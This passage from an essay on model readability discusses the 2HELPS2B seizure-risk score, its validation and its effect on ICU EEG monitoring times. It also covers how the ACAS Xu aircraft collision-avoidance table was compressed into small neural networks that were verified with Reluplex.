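|---|---|---|---|
| Logistic regression | 29 | real numbers | 0.844 |
| 2HELPS2B | 6 | whole numbers | 0.819 |
| Shorter score | 4 | whole numbers | 0.801 |
| Logistic regression limited to four inputs | 4 | real numbers | 0.742 |

The AUC of 2HELPS2B was 0.025 lower than that of a regression too complex to work out at the bedside. In the last row, the regression did worse than the shorter score because the standard way of choosing the regression's inputs missed a good combination. Whole numbers are also real numbers, so the best four-input regression must fit the training data at least as well as the shorter score. A thorough search can therefore recover accuracy that people might otherwise think was lost to the requirement to be readable.

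Ustun and Rudin did not compare the score with a neural network on this task, so the full loss may be larger than 0.025. Both kinds of model in the table also need a specialist to identify findings in the recording first, a skill that takes neurologists extensive training. Cleveland Clinic's *Harnessing AI to Bring Real Time EEG Interpretation to the ICU* describes AI software that analyses the recordings directly, and a plan to use it to monitor hundreds of beds from one centre. The software detects seizures as they happen, whereas 2HELPS2B estimates who is likely to have one.

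The score also worked on new patients. In *Assessment of the Validity of the 2HELPS2B Score*, Struck, Tabaeizadeh Fesharaki and colleagues (2020) applied it to 2,111 patients at six centres and found an AUC of 0.804. Seizures were somewhat more common than predicted. For example, 34% of patients with a score of 2 had seizures, compared with a predicted 27%. The first hour of recording was enough to calculate a useful score. Among patients who scored 0 in that hour and had no seizure during it, 3.1% had one later. Struck and colleagues recommend monitoring for one hour for a score of 0, 12 hours for a score of 1, and at least 24 hours for anything higher.

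### Outcomes in hospitals

The largest reported benefit comes from the University of Wisconsin and Massachusetts General Hospital, where two of the score's developers worked. Kingery writes in *Simple Machine Learning Scorecard for Seizures is Saving Lives* that monitoring time per patient fell by 63.6% in the first year, which saved $6.1 million and allowed the hospitals to monitor nearly three times as many patients. The last figure may not be a separate finding, because after a 63.6% cut in time per patient, the same total monitoring time would cover 2.75 times as many patients. Kingery describes no comparison with hospitals that did not use the score.

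A more detailed study found a smaller effect. In January 2025, a Texas hospital system began adding the score and the recommended monitoring time to its EEG reports. Valaparla, Sharma and colleagues (2025), in *Optimization of continuous EEG monitoring in the inpatient setting*, compared the two months before this change with the four months after. The table shows average monitoring times for patients with low scores.

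| Score | Before | After | Recommended |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 22.4 hours | 16.4 hours | 1 hour |
| 1 | 27.6 hours | 22 hours | 12 hours |
| 2 | 30.8 hours | 26 hours | 24 hours |

Valaparla and colleagues report an overall reduction of 22.5%, which matches the fall from December, the higher of the two months before the change, to February, the lowest month after it. The averages for the two periods differ by only about 16%. The hospitals also trained and reminded their staff, so the score may not account for the whole reduction.

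Doctors kept patients with a score of 0 on the monitor for 16 times as long as recommended, even though they could see exactly how the score worked. In the apartment experiments, too, people who understood a model did not follow it more closely. But many of the longest recordings in Texas were of patients whose hearts had stopped, and the doctors may have been using the EEG to judge the chances of recovery, which the score does not address.

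All 18 adults who had seizures during monitoring after the change had scores above 2, so the score missed no recorded seizures. Valaparla and colleagues acknowledge that they cannot rule out silent seizures after monitoring stopped. Clio Rubinos, a neurologist at the University of North Carolina, told VJNeurology that the score had reduced monitoring of low-risk patients there without significantly changing how often seizures occurred. *Application of the 2HELPS2B Score for Seizure Detection in the ICU*, another before-and-after study, covers 235 patients. Monitoring times fell at every risk level, but the fall was significant only for patients with a score of 0, who made up 57% of the total.

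None of this shows that the score saves lives, and its developers say so. Shorter monitoring lets a hospital monitor more people, but how much they benefit is uncertain. The review *Adult Critical Care Electroencephalography Monitoring for Seizures* describes a Swiss trial that randomly assigned 364 patients to continuous monitoring for 30 to 48 hours or to two 20-minute recordings. Continuous monitoring detected more seizures, but about the same proportion of each group had died six months later.

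The hospital results also do not measure the value of readability. In *A Tool That Helps Predict a Brain-Damaging Seizure* (Duke Today, 2025), Rudin, who helped develop the score, said that no model had done this job before. Hospitals were therefore comparing the score with no model, and a neural network of similar accuracy might have saved as much time. Readability may still have helped the score to spread. Its co-developer Brandon Westover credits its simple arithmetic for its wide use, and estimates that at least 90% of hospitals with EEG services in intensive care will use it.

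### An aircraft table too large for the aircraft

The designers of ACAS Xu, a collision-avoidance system for unmanned aircraft, had the opposite problem, because their table was too big. When another aircraft comes near, the system, which is part of the ACAS X family, either reports no conflict or advises a weak or strong turn to the left or right. Julian, Kochenderfer and Owen (2018) describe the table in *Deep Neural Network Compression for Aircraft Collision Avoidance Systems*. It has seven inputs, including the distance to the other aircraft, both speeds and the previous advice. For each of 120 million input combinations, it lists a score for each of the five options, and the system picks the option with the highest score.

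The designers wrote down a model of how aircraft move and how bad collisions and unnecessary alerts are. A computer then calculated this table from the model using dynamic programming, which works out the score of each option from the scores of the situations it could lead to. Unlike the medical models, the table was not learned from examples, so it has no training sample to overfit, but its quality is limited by the designers' assumptions and the spacing of its grid.

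Every entry in the table has a definite meaning, such as the value of a strong left turn in one situation. Yet a person who read one situation per second would need almost four years to finish. The full table took up hundreds of gigabytes, and a thinned-out version more than 2 gigabytes. Certifying new aircraft computers is slow and expensive, so Julian and colleagues wanted something under 120 megabytes that would run on old ones.

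| Form | Storage | Situations with different advice from the thinned table |
|---|---|---|
| Thinned table | over 2,000 MB | none |
| Decision trees | up to 100 MB | over 6% |
| Neural network | 2.4 MB | 2% |

Trees are a more readable way to compress a table than a network, but here they needed far more space and still made at least three times as many errors. A tree gives one set of scores to each box of situations, so it needs many boxes to approximate scores that change gradually. The network can approximate them with about 600,000 weights.

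The best two options often have nearly equal scores, so a tiny error in the network's copy of the scores can swap them and change the advice. Julian and colleagues therefore penalised the network more heavily for scoring the best option too low or another option too high. With this penalty, the network kept 90% to 94% of the table's turning advice, compared with 72% to 74% without it.

One large network took 50 times as long as the table to give its advice. The researchers replaced it with 45 small networks, each for a different combination of previous advice and time until the aircraft reach the same height. Only one network has to run in each situation, which made the system slightly faster than the table. The researchers then simulated 10 million encounters.

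| System | Near collisions per 10,000 encounters | Encounters in which the advised turn reversed |
|---|---|---|
| Table | 1.47 | 2.7% |
| First set of small networks | 1.85 | 4.8% |
| Final set of small networks | 1.45 | 3.1% |

The first set of networks would have led to about 25% more near collisions than the table, partly because the table includes a penalty that switches on abruptly when two aircraft are on course to pass too close. A network computes a continuous function, so it represents such jumps badly. The researchers removed the penalty from the training data and applied it afterwards with an explicit formula, so the final system combines networks with a written rule. They also trained the networks to allow for adjustments that the system makes to the scores in flight.

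The networks were about as safe as the table, and they did better in some simulated encounters. The table treats every situation like the nearest point on its grid, while the networks' scores change smoothly between points. Making the inputs discrete had reduced the table's precision somewhat, as it did in the pneumonia model.

The weights are no easier to read than those of other networks. When Julian and colleagues removed the smallest 60% of weights from the large network, its errors doubled, so sparsity would not have made it readable either. But each of the small networks has only about 11,000 parameters, few enough for formal verification. Julian and colleagues point to a verification method called Reluplex, which Guy Katz and others used in 2017 to prove properties of networks built for ACAS Xu. For example, they proved that one network always advises a strong right turn when another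 aircraft is near and approaching from the left.

Software could check the table for the same property by going through its entries, since each one fixes the advice for all the situations nearest to it. This was possible even though the table was too large for a person to read in full or for the aircraft's computers. The network's advantage was that it was smaller, and the proofs partly made up for the designers no longer being able to look up an entry. The safety results come from simulations, and Julian and colleagues write that no certified safety-critical aircraft system had used a neural network before.
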